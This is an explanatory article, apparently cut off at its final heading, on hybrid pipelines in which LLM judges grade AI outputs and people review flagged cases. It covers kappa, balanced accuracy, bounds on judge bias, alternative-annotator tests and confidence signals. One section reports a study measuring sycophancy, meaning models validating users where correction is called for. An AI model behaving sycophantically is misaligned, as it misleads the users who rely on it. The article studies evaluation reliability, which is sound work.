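# Human Review of Flagged Cases in Automated AI Evaluation, and the Problem of Validating the Evaluator

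## What is a hybrid evaluation pipeline?

A hybrid evaluation pipeline is a procedure for grading an AI system's outputs in which a machine grades every output and people grade a selected part. The machine is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind modern chatbots. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. In the simplest arrangement, people see only the cases that look like failures or on which the judge seems unsure. This saves a great deal of labour, but whether the resulting figures deserve trust depends largely on which of the judge's errors people see.

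### Why machines grade AI outputs

A program can grade some outputs without any judgement, for example by checking an answer against the only correct one or by running tests on software a model wrote. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends such code-based graders wherever they suffice, because they are fast, cheap and reproducible. They are also brittle. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive software framework around the model, the score rose to 95%.

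A summary or a conversation has many acceptable forms, and no program can list them all. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely the wording of an output matches a reference text. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that these metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. People can assess these qualities, but slowly. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study in which an LLM judge cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts.

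Automation can also make evaluation more consistent, because one grader can apply the same criteria to every model. NAAIMES, a network through which nine countries and the European Union coordinate their work on AI measurement, mentions both advantages in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to drift towards measuring qualities that a machine can score easily instead of the quality they set out to measure.

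### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge works from a prompt. Li and colleagues divide the input into four parts: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge returns a result, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a widely copied set of prompts. These prompts instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and then give its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

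The verdict may be a score, a preference between two answers (with a tie allowed), or a pass or fail. Zheng and colleagues' prompt uses a score from 1 to 10. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, uses pass or fail, with the label "yes" if the agent's answer is correct and "no" otherwise. These forms cannot be reliably converted into one another. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees the two side by side.

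Giving a model judge a reference answer can greatly reduce its errors. On a small set of mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem first and included its solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

### MT-Bench and the spread of LLM judges

Others had already used models as graders, but Zheng and colleagues were the first to study the practice systematically, and later work takes their study as the starting point. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, who cast around 3,000 votes. To limit the effect of answer order, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts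 as ties. This was necessary because GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time on pairs of deliberately similar answers.

On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers in 85% of comparisons, and the labellers agreed with one another in 81%. These figures made the method respectable, but they leave out ties and so cover 859 of the 1,343 votes that compared GPT-4 with a person. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where random guessing would give 33%. Both sets of figures support the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 matched people about as well as people matched each other, but neither shows that a judge is right five times out of six.

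Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on natural language generation, the branch of computing concerned with producing text. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a judge against people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) had already argued that LLM judges were being adopted faster than they were being scrutinized. Official guidance came late. When NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The comment period closed in March 2026.

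### The stages of a pipeline

The process starts with a set of responses, such as a model's answers to several thousand test questions. The LLM judge gives each response a verdict, sometimes with a measure of its confidence.

A rule then selects which cases to flag for human review. The simplest rule flags every response that the judge marked as a failure. Another flags verdicts on which the judge's confidence is low. *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, a study of job advertisements, cites this kind of review as a precedent for its own procedure. A confidence rule needs a threshold, which determines how many cases reach the next stage. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) shows this effect in a system that uses an LLM in place of the human reviewer. Small programs compare every pair of answers, and low-confidence pairs go to the LLM. Depending on the threshold, the system can use only the programs,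 only the LLM, or a mix of the two. With one small model as the second stage, an intermediate threshold reached 82.20% accuracy at 2.19 times the speed of grading everything with that model.

Evaluators can also run two automatic graders and flag the cases on which they differ. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, people reviewed 27 cases in which a grader with access to a record of the agent's actions had found a safety or robustness problem that a plain LLM judge had missed. The reviewers did not know which grader had raised the alarm. They sided with the better-informed grader in 25 of the 27. (The benchmark's authors call that grader "hybrid" although no person takes part in it. The vocabulary is unsettled, and Li and colleagues call the combination of judge and people a human-AI collaboration system.)

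A pipeline can also choose cases for human review without using flags. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes systems in which the judge scores continuously and people periodically audit a sample, whether or not anything in it looks wrong.

People grade the selected cases, and the evaluator merges the two sets of verdicts. On a flagged case the human verdict replaces the judge's. On every other case the judge's verdict stands, and the share of such cases is the pipeline's coverage. If the evaluation measures how often a model fails, the published number is

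reported failure rate = (failures that people confirm among the flagged cases + failures that the judge records among the rest) ÷ all cases.

If the rule flags every case the judge marked as a failure, the second term is zero. The published rate then counts only failures that a person has confirmed, while every case the judge marked as a success is accepted without human review. Readers cannot tell from the percentage alone how many of the verdicts behind it came from people.

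### Three uses of human labels

A human label is a person's verdict on one case. In the pipeline just described, its purpose is to correct the judge's verdict on that case. A reviewer looks at a flagged response, decides that the judge was wrong, and changes the record. This correction provides little information about the cases that no one reviewed.

Human labels can also be used to estimate the judge's error rates, so that each label represents many cases no one reviewed. Yang and colleagues used LLMs to sort 14,171 papers by topic. To estimate how often the LLMs had wrongly excluded a paper, they drew 120 of the excluded papers at random, and two people read each one. Both readers agreed with the exclusion in 117 cases. NAAIMES mentions a more elaborate technique, prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to remove the bias from an estimate based on many machine scores.

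Human review can also help decide whether the judge may replace people altogether. Researchers compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a sample and, if they agree closely enough, accept the judge's verdicts on all other cases. *AMA-Bench* reports that its judge matched the human verdict in 92.67% of 300 sampled cases, and takes this as evidence of reliable alignment with human judgement. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, had two LLM judges grade 21,600 responses. Three annotators labelled 1,000 of these, and the judges agreed with their majority verdict about 91% of the time, but the other 20,600 responses have no human label. Anthropic similarly advises engineers to calibrate the judge closely against experts and, once the system is robust, to use human review only occasionally.

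These purposes require different ways of choosing cases. Reviewers looking for wrong verdicts should focus on cases where the judge is uncertain, but estimating an error rate requires a random sample of all cases, including unflagged ones. NAAIMES accordingly asks for a representative sample when evaluators validate a judge. Labels from flagged cases alone are poor evidence of the judge's overall accuracy, however many a team collects.

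### How to measure a judge's errors

Deciding whether a verdict is wrong requires a reference standard, which is the verdict treated as correct. In practice, this is usually a human label or the majority of several human labels. Testing a judge against this standard is called meta-evaluation. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys attempts to give this task to LLMs too, as "judges of judges". This leaves open the question of who checks the second judge.

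When the judge's task is to find failures, a "positive" is a response that it flags. The comparison has four possible outcomes:

- A true positive is a flagged response that really fails.
- A false positive is a flagged response that is in fact acceptable, a false alarm.
- A false negative is a failure that the judge did not flag.
- A true negative is an acceptable response that the judge left alone.

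The agreement rate is the share of all cases on which judge and reference standard give the same verdict, so it adds the true positives to the true negatives. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two graders who both pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their overall proportions of verdicts but assigned them independently. Suppose that a judge and a person each pass 80 of 100 responses and agree on 84. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.50. Had each of them passed only 50, chance would give 0.50 and the same 84% agreement would yield a kappa of 0.68. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

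Percent agreement and kappa are comparable only if they cover the same cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and reported agreement of 79–85% but kappas of 0.38–0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since 85% agreement on two evenly balanced outcomes gives a kappa of 0.70. Their agreement rate excludes the comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them.

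Judge bias is the judge's average score minus the average true score. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a policy assistant for students, with GPT-5.4 and human raters grading its answers from 0 to 2. For correctness, the judge averaged 1.442 and the raters 1.240, a bias of about +0.20 if the raters were right, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.144. For groundedness, or whether the source documents support the answer, the bias was only 0.035, but kappa was still a modest 0.400. A judge can therefore have nearly the right average score while disagreeing with people on many individual cases.

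### Single verdicts and totals

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 10,000 responses, of which 500 truly fail. The judge flags 600 responses, and 300 of those truly fail.

| | Truly fails | Truly acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 300 (true positives) | 300 (false positives) | 600 |
| Judge does not flag it | 200 (false negatives) | 9,200 (true negatives) | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

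A hybrid evaluation pipeline can be judged on the accuracy of its individual verdicts or of the total it reports. A developer who wants to fix or block failing responses cares about the individual verdicts. A regulator who wants to know how often the model fails needs only the total, which can be accurate even when some verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

An automated judge can disagree with human annotators on individual answers and still produce a similar overall score. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examines how completely models recall obscure and conflicting facts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers on a three-way scale, and three graduate annotators graded them again. On Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the judge and annotators differed in almost 10% of cases, but the share graded as complete recall was 41.86% from the judge and 40.40% from the annotators.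 Some of the disagreements presumably cancelled out, and others may have been between the two lower grades, which would not affect that share.

The remedies also differ. Prediction-powered inference can make a total more accurate without changing any verdict. A reviewer who clears the 300 false alarms in the table corrects 300 verdicts but finds none of the 200 failures that the judge did not flag.

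## Does agreement with human labels show that a judge is accurate?

An LLM judge can agree with people on nearly every case and still give a wrong result. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs fail. A judge that passes every output agrees with a faultless human grader 98% of the time, but reports a failure rate of zero.

A judge that catches real failures may be right no more often than one that flags nothing. In the earlier hypothetical example, the judge was right on 9,500 of 10,000 responses, or 95%. Only 500 responses truly failed, so a judge that flagged nothing would also have been right on 9,500.

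### What kappa and balanced accuracy repair

Cohen's kappa distinguishes these two judges. The judge that flags nothing has a kappa of 0 because it agrees with the reference standard exactly as often as chance predicts. The other judge has a kappa of 0.52. Real judges can also have similar agreement rates but different kappas. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges' preferences with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27.

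Kappa still depends on how common failures are. Suppose only 1% of responses fail, and the working judge still catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 3.2% of acceptable responses. Its agreement rate rises to 96.5% and its kappa falls to 0.24, although the judge has not changed. This makes it hard to compare kappas from test sets with different failure rates.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. It is the average of sensitivity, the share of true failures that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag. For the working judge, this is (60% + 96.8%) ÷ 2 = 78.4%, whatever the failure rate. A judge that flags nothing always gets 50%.

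Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing between judges. Their argument starts from the way a judge distorts a failure rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If two models differ in their true failure rates, the difference the judge measures is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also preserves the largest share of any true difference between models.

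In one of their cases, two judges graded 1,000 examples, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable examples. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but A had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). If two models' true violation rates were ten points apart, A would show a gap of about six points and B about five.

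Judge A is still the worse choice for estimating the violation rate. It flagged 19.6% of the examples and Judge B flagged 11.6%, while the true rate was 8.3%. Because most outputs are acceptable, even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, and balanced accuracy does not show this.

The argument about differences between models also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's outputs. In 100,000 scenarios simulated by Collot and colleagues, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. Each simulated judge had fixed error rates, so the simulation cannot test that assumption.

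### How much bias an agreement rate allows

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, drop the assumption and ask how far a judge's average score can stray when its agreement rate is known. They describe the judge's behaviour on one model's outputs with three numbers. The share of outputs that truly pass is b. The probability that the judge passes an output that truly passes is p, and the probability that it fails an output that truly fails is q. Then

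agreement rate = bp + (1 − b)q

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

The bias is the share of all outputs that the judge wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails, while the disagreement rate is the sum of these shares. The bias is zero when both kinds of error are equally common, and it is as large as the disagreement rate when all the errors are of one kind.

According to the paper's Proposition 2, if the agreement rate is r, the judge's average can be as much as 1 − r too high or too low. The full upward bias is possible only if the true score is at most r, because a judge can wrongly pass only outputs that truly fail. Similarly, the full downward bias requires a true score of at least 1 − r. At 90% agreement, a judge could give a model with a true score of 60% any score from 50% to 70%.

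### A judge whose errors all had one direction

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of sycophancy in which an LLM judge reached this limit. The paper defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning validating what a user says when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. To check the judge, three of the authors independently labelled 299 responses without seeing its verdicts, then discussed their disagreements and finalized the labels.

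| | People: inappropriate agreement | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 131 | 24 | 155 |
| Judge does not flag it | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 131 | 168 | 299 |

The judge did well by the usual measures. It agreed with the human majority on 91.97% of responses, with a kappa of 0.840 and a balanced accuracy of 92.86%. But all 24 disagreements were responses that the judge flagged and the majority accepted. As a result, the judge flagged inappropriate agreement in 51.8% of responses, while the human majority found it in 43.8%. This gap of 8.0 percentage points equals the disagreement rate, which is the largest gap possible under Proposition 2.

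Ambiguous cases explain only part of the gap. The judge disagreed with the majority more often when the annotators were split two to one (6 of 28 responses) than when they were unanimous (18 of 269), but three-quarters of the disagreements were on responses that all three annotators had labeled the same way. Individual annotators flagged between 36.8% and 46.5% of the responses, so the judge was stricter than any of them.

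The authors conclude that their grader applies a somewhat broader definition of inappropriate agreement than people do. They do not treat the majority label as infallible. They also caution that the 93.7% average agreement among the annotators does not measure independent reliability, because they had discussed the conflicts first.

The same tendency would distort the results more where sycophancy is rare. The judge flagged 14.3% of the responses that people accepted. With that false-alarm rate, it would flag 18.6% of all responses if the true rate of sycophancy were 5%, but its balanced accuracy would still be 92.86%.

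The judge's errors distort comparisons between two conditions less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the query raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the profile, most of the bias cancels, and the true effect is slightly larger, about 8.1 points. The judge does not receive the name of the condition, but it reads the conversation, so its errors could still vary with the condition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list this as a limitation and do not claim that the error rates are the same.

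Researchers often call a judge validated on weaker evidence than a kappa of 0.840. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of personalized safety in models that interpret images, reports a kappa of 0.680 between GPT-5 and human annotators, and kappas above 0.82 between GPT-5 and two other models. It concludes that GPT-5 is a "reliable and unbiased" judge. These figures cannot show that GPT-5 is unbiased, because kappa does not measure the direction of errors, and models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

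Evaluators can easily report the direction of a judge's errors. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of culturally grounded assistance in East and Southeast Asia, reports how often each judge agrees with the human consensus and how far above or below it the judge scores on average. GPT-5 mini came within one point of the consensus 90.1% of the time and scored 0.126 points below it on average. GPT-5.4 mini came within one point 65.6% of the time and scored 0.757 points below. Its average error, ignoring direction, was 0.959 points, which implies that about nine-tenths of its total error was downward.

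### Can a biased judge still rank models correctly?

A bias that is the same for every model does not change their ranking, but a bias that differs between models can, even when the agreement rate is high. At 90% agreement, a model with a true score of 70% could appear to score 60%, while one with a true score of 55% appears to score 65%. Without further assumptions, an evaluator can safely rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), where r is the agreement rate. That is 20 points in this example. At the 85% agreement often quoted from MT-Bench, the gap must exceed 30 points.

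Leading models often differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that to be sure of ranking them correctly, a judge would have to agree with human labels more than 99% of the time on every model's outputs. This calculation assumes the worst case that a high agreement rate can't rule out, and most judges will distort the rankings less than that.

Proposition 1 describes a case in which better models get lower scores. A judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and its answers serve as the key for grading models that are strictly better than it, meaning that they are right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model X is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model Y is right on those 80 and 15 more. Both models get full credit for the 80. On the other 20 the key is wrong, so a model gets a point for each wrong answer and none for each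 right one. Model X therefore scores 95%, though its true accuracy is 85%, and model Y scores 85%, though its true accuracy is 95%.

Dorner and colleagues illustrate this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4, which answers 84% of the questions correctly, to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. In a more realistic trial, Llama-3 70B, which answers 79% correctly, graded the top ten models on a public MMLU ranking from July 2024. Ranking the models by its grades strongly disturbed their true order but did not reverse it.

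The complete reversal depends on conditions that real evaluations meet only in part. Better models are not right everywhere a weaker one is right, and a question with four options allows a model and the judge to make different mistakes. The result also concerns a judge that must supply the answer itself. A judge with a reliable reference answer in its prompt is in a much better position. But evaluators most want help with new models that may be better than any available judge, and there the conditions of the proposition are most nearly met. (The same paper proves a limit on how many human labels such a judge can save.)

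Researchers can also check whether the judge ranks a set of systems in the same order as people do. A judge that is poor on single cases can still rank systems well, because opposite errors can cancel out, as they can in totals. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites research on conversational systems in which automatic and human rankings matched perfectly, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric.

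A judge that ranks existing systems well may not rank new ones well, however. Dietz and colleagues tested an LLM evaluator called Umbrela on search systems from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running evaluation exercise for information retrieval. They used Umbrela itself to reorder each system's results, as a developer might. Human assessors judged the reordered results better, but Umbrela and the assessors now disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share for the original systems. Umbrela gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while the assessors' scores for them were only 0.68 to 0.72.

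### Agreement depends on the task

A judge validated on one task may do badly on another. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people which of two chatbot answers containing advertising they preferred, with ties allowed. The best of eight judges matched their choices only 48% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. A majority vote of all eight judges did about the same.

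Agreement can vary just as much within one task. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar and colleagues studied judgements along 21 dimensions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reports that the study's weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. An average over the 21 dimensions would hide those on which the judge is of little use. The 2025 study reports that the experts' agreement with one another also varied, with weighted kappas from 0.11 to 0.84 and a median of 0.58.

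Since people also disagree with one another, many researchers treat the level of agreement among people as the ceiling for a judge. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to predict human verdicts in user experience research. At first the judge gave a favourable verdict in 43% of the cases where people gave an unfavourable one. A one-sentence instruction to be more conservative raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. Expert annotators had an average kappa of 0.724 with one another, so the authors say the judge reached 67% of human agreement.

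This comparison overstates how well the judge does relative to people, because the 0.48 is agreement with a majority vote and the 0.724 is agreement between pairs of individuals. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), whose judge agreed with the human majority more closely than people agreed with each other, warns that the two figures are not symmetric, because a majority vote removes some of the individuals' noise. Suppose three people each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68% of cases, but their majority is right on about 90%. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with that majority on 74% of cases, so it appears to be more accurate than each person when it is equally accurate.

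### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a fairer comparison, the alt-test, which checks whether an LLM represents the other human annotators as well as the person it would replace does. They argue that no fixed level of accuracy or kappa can show whether an LLM may replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

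The researcher sets aside one annotator and compares both that person's labels and the LLM's with the labels of the remaining annotators. On each item, either the person or the LLM is closer to the others, or they tie. The test counts the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close and the share on which the person is at least as close, so ties enter both shares. The null hypothesis is that

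LLM's share ≤ person's share − ε,

where ε is a margin that allows for the lower cost of machine labels. A paired t-test decides whether to reject this hypothesis, and rejection counts as a win for the LLM. The researcher repeats the procedure for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. If the LLM wins against at least half of the annotators, it passes.

The choice of margin can decide whether the LLM wins. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, allowing the LLM to trail experts by more because experts cost more. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM is closer on 18, the person is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the LLM's share is 0.78 and the person's is 0.82. The LLM wins with a margin of 0.2, where the p-value is about 0.007, but not with a margin of 0.1, where it is about 0.17.

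The study tested six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset that had made LLM judges respectable. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o was at least as close as the excluded expert on 77% of MT-Bench items on average, yet it won against none of the three experts. The models date from 2024 and the MT-Bench subset had only 120 items, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. It does show that when ties count in the LLM's favour, a score can be as high as 77% without earning a pass.

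### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires the same annotators to label every item, and many datasets do not meet this condition. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed it by comparing panels of labels instead of individual people. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw a panel of human labels, normally three.
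3. Copy the panel and replace one of its labels, chosen at random, with the LLM's.
4. Calculate the agreement within the all-human panels and within the mixed panels. The authors use Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works with more than two annotators.
5. Repeat these steps many times (300 in their experiments) and record the change in agreement each time, adding the margin.

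The null hypothesis is that agreement in the mixed panels, plus the margin, is no higher than agreement in the all-human panels. The LLM passes if the fifth percentile of the recorded values is above zero.

For panels of three, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − human agreement). Disagreement can therefore grow by at most a tenth, and the margin is smaller when people agree more. On SummEval, a set of graded summaries, human agreement was 0.60, so the margin was 0.04. Replacing one human label with GPT-5.6 Luna's lowered agreement to 0.52, so Luna failed. On a set of image captions, human agreement was 0.87 and the margin was 0.013, so a judge that kept agreement at 0.85 also failed.

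Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models don't accept every kind of input, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. When prompted to reason step by step, the judge passed in 71 of them (35.3%). Taking each judge's best result from up to five prompting techniques raised this to 95 (47.3%), but that figure is somewhat high because more attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion or hate speech.

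Researchers can check the test against known answers on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with established labels. The average annotator is 94% accurate on these images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where a right answer exists, but most evaluations that need an LLM judge have no such answer.

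### What passing licenses

A pass justifies using the LLM in place of one more annotator from the same pool, on the same task and similar items. Omar and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new task. Neither test shows that one LLM label is as good as the majority vote of several people.

Agreement with human labels is weak evidence of accuracy when the labels themselves are unreliable. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass AltRA-Test when human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that its judge of argument quality matched or exceeded an excluded annotator 84.1% of the time on the alt-test's measure. But pairs of annotators agreed on only 56.0% of items, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. The judge did match the majority vote on 72.0% of items,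 so it captured some of the judgment that people share, but the 84.1% owes much to ties and to excluded annotators who often disagreed with the others.

A judge can also pass while misrepresenting some of the annotators. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when Omar and colleagues drew panels from all annotators. When the LLMs had to pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B did. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

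A judge can also pass either test and still report a biased failure rate. Both tests measure how closely labels match but ignore the direction of the mismatches, and neither can detect errors that the judge shares with people. Suppose half of 1,000 responses fail. Each annotator mislabels 10% of the responses, with as many false alarms as missed failures, so each reports a failure rate of 50%. An LLM judge mislabels only 8%, but all of its errors are false alarms. It agrees with the annotators more often than they agree with one another, so with enough items it would pass, even though it would report a failure rate of 58%.

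## Can a judge tell which cases need a human?

An LLM judge can only partly tell which cases need a human. An agreement rate describes all of a judge's verdicts, but a hybrid pipeline must identify the individual verdicts that people would reject. Judges tend to be less confident on those verdicts, so confidence is a useful signal, but raw confidence scores are usually too high to use as thresholds. A few hundred human labels are enough to find a threshold that probably keeps disagreement with people below a chosen limit. In the best-known test of this method, the judges left about 40% of cases undecided.

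### Signals of doubt

Token probability is the confidence signal that takes the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the judge must answer "A" or "B", the probability of the letter it chose serves as its confidence. This method requires access to the probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. Stated confidence works without them, because the prompt includes an instruction for the judge to write down how confident it is.

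Evaluators can also ask the same judge more than once and look for disagreement. For comparisons between two answers, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes showing the judge the pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities it gives to the same answer. Suppose the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.95 when it comes first but 0.35 when it comes second. The first run alone would suggest near certainty, but the average of 0.65 better reflects how weak the preference is.

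Disagreement between different judges can also be used to flag cases for human review. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three LLM judges graded the accuracy of a model's answers, and pairs of judges agreed on 89.4% of verdicts on average. People would review about one case in ten if every disagreement between two such judges were flagged, and at most 16% of cases if any disagreement among the three were flagged.

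Different models can still make the same mistake, and then nothing is flagged. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Song's experiment, on errors planted in code and documents, suggests that using a different model for the second review still helps. Two reviews by the same model both found 52.2% of the errors that either found, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. This evidence is tentative because Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

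*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combines repeated runs with examples of human judgement in a method called simulated annotators. Each prompt contains several preferences from one human annotator, and the judge predicts that annotator's verdict on a new pair of answers. The method repeats this with other sets of examples, typically five examples for each of five annotators, and averages the probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

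### Calibration and ranking

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts a calibrated judge gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort verdicts into bands of similar confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band, is the expected calibration error.

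Jung and colleagues found that token probability was a poorly calibrated measure of a judge's confidence. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions with human preferences, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72.4% of response pairs and had a calibration error of 0.217. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 94%.

Overconfidence of this kind makes a threshold nearly useless. Suppose an evaluator wants 85% agreement with people and therefore accepts every verdict in which the judge is at least 85% confident. Jung and colleagues tried this rule with GPT-4 on ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots. It accepted 95.2% of the verdicts and met the 85% target in 0.1% of runs. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all cases, so even if every rejected verdict had been a disagreement, agreement on the rest would have been only about 82%.

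If a judge is overconfident by a constant amount, raising the threshold easily corrects it, but a confidence signal that fails to separate right verdicts from wrong ones is harder to correct. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5.

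Badshah and colleagues compared five signals on the human preferences in MT-Bench. These are their results with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge:

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Whether the verdict survives a change of order | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.174 | 0.777 |
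| Simulated annotators | 0.182 | 0.600 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error and the worst AUROC. Across four judges and three datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.450 to 0.502, so it was no better than chance at finding errors. A judge that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help reviewers decide which cases to check first. A low calibration error is therefore not enough to justify using a signal to flag cases.

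The results for simulated annotators conflict. Jung and colleagues found that, with GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, simulated annotators separated right from wrong verdicts better than token probability did (AUROC 0.723 against 0.642). Badshah and colleagues tested two Qwen models on three datasets and found that simulated annotators did worse than token probability in all six combinations, although their calibration error was lower every time. Anyone using a confidence signal should therefore test it on the judge they plan to use.

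Human preferences also explain less of the gains that Jung and colleagues found than the method's name suggests. When they replaced the annotators' preferences in the examples with random ones, the AUROC fell only from 0.723 to 0.705. Most of the improvement over token probability apparently came from averaging over varied prompts.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

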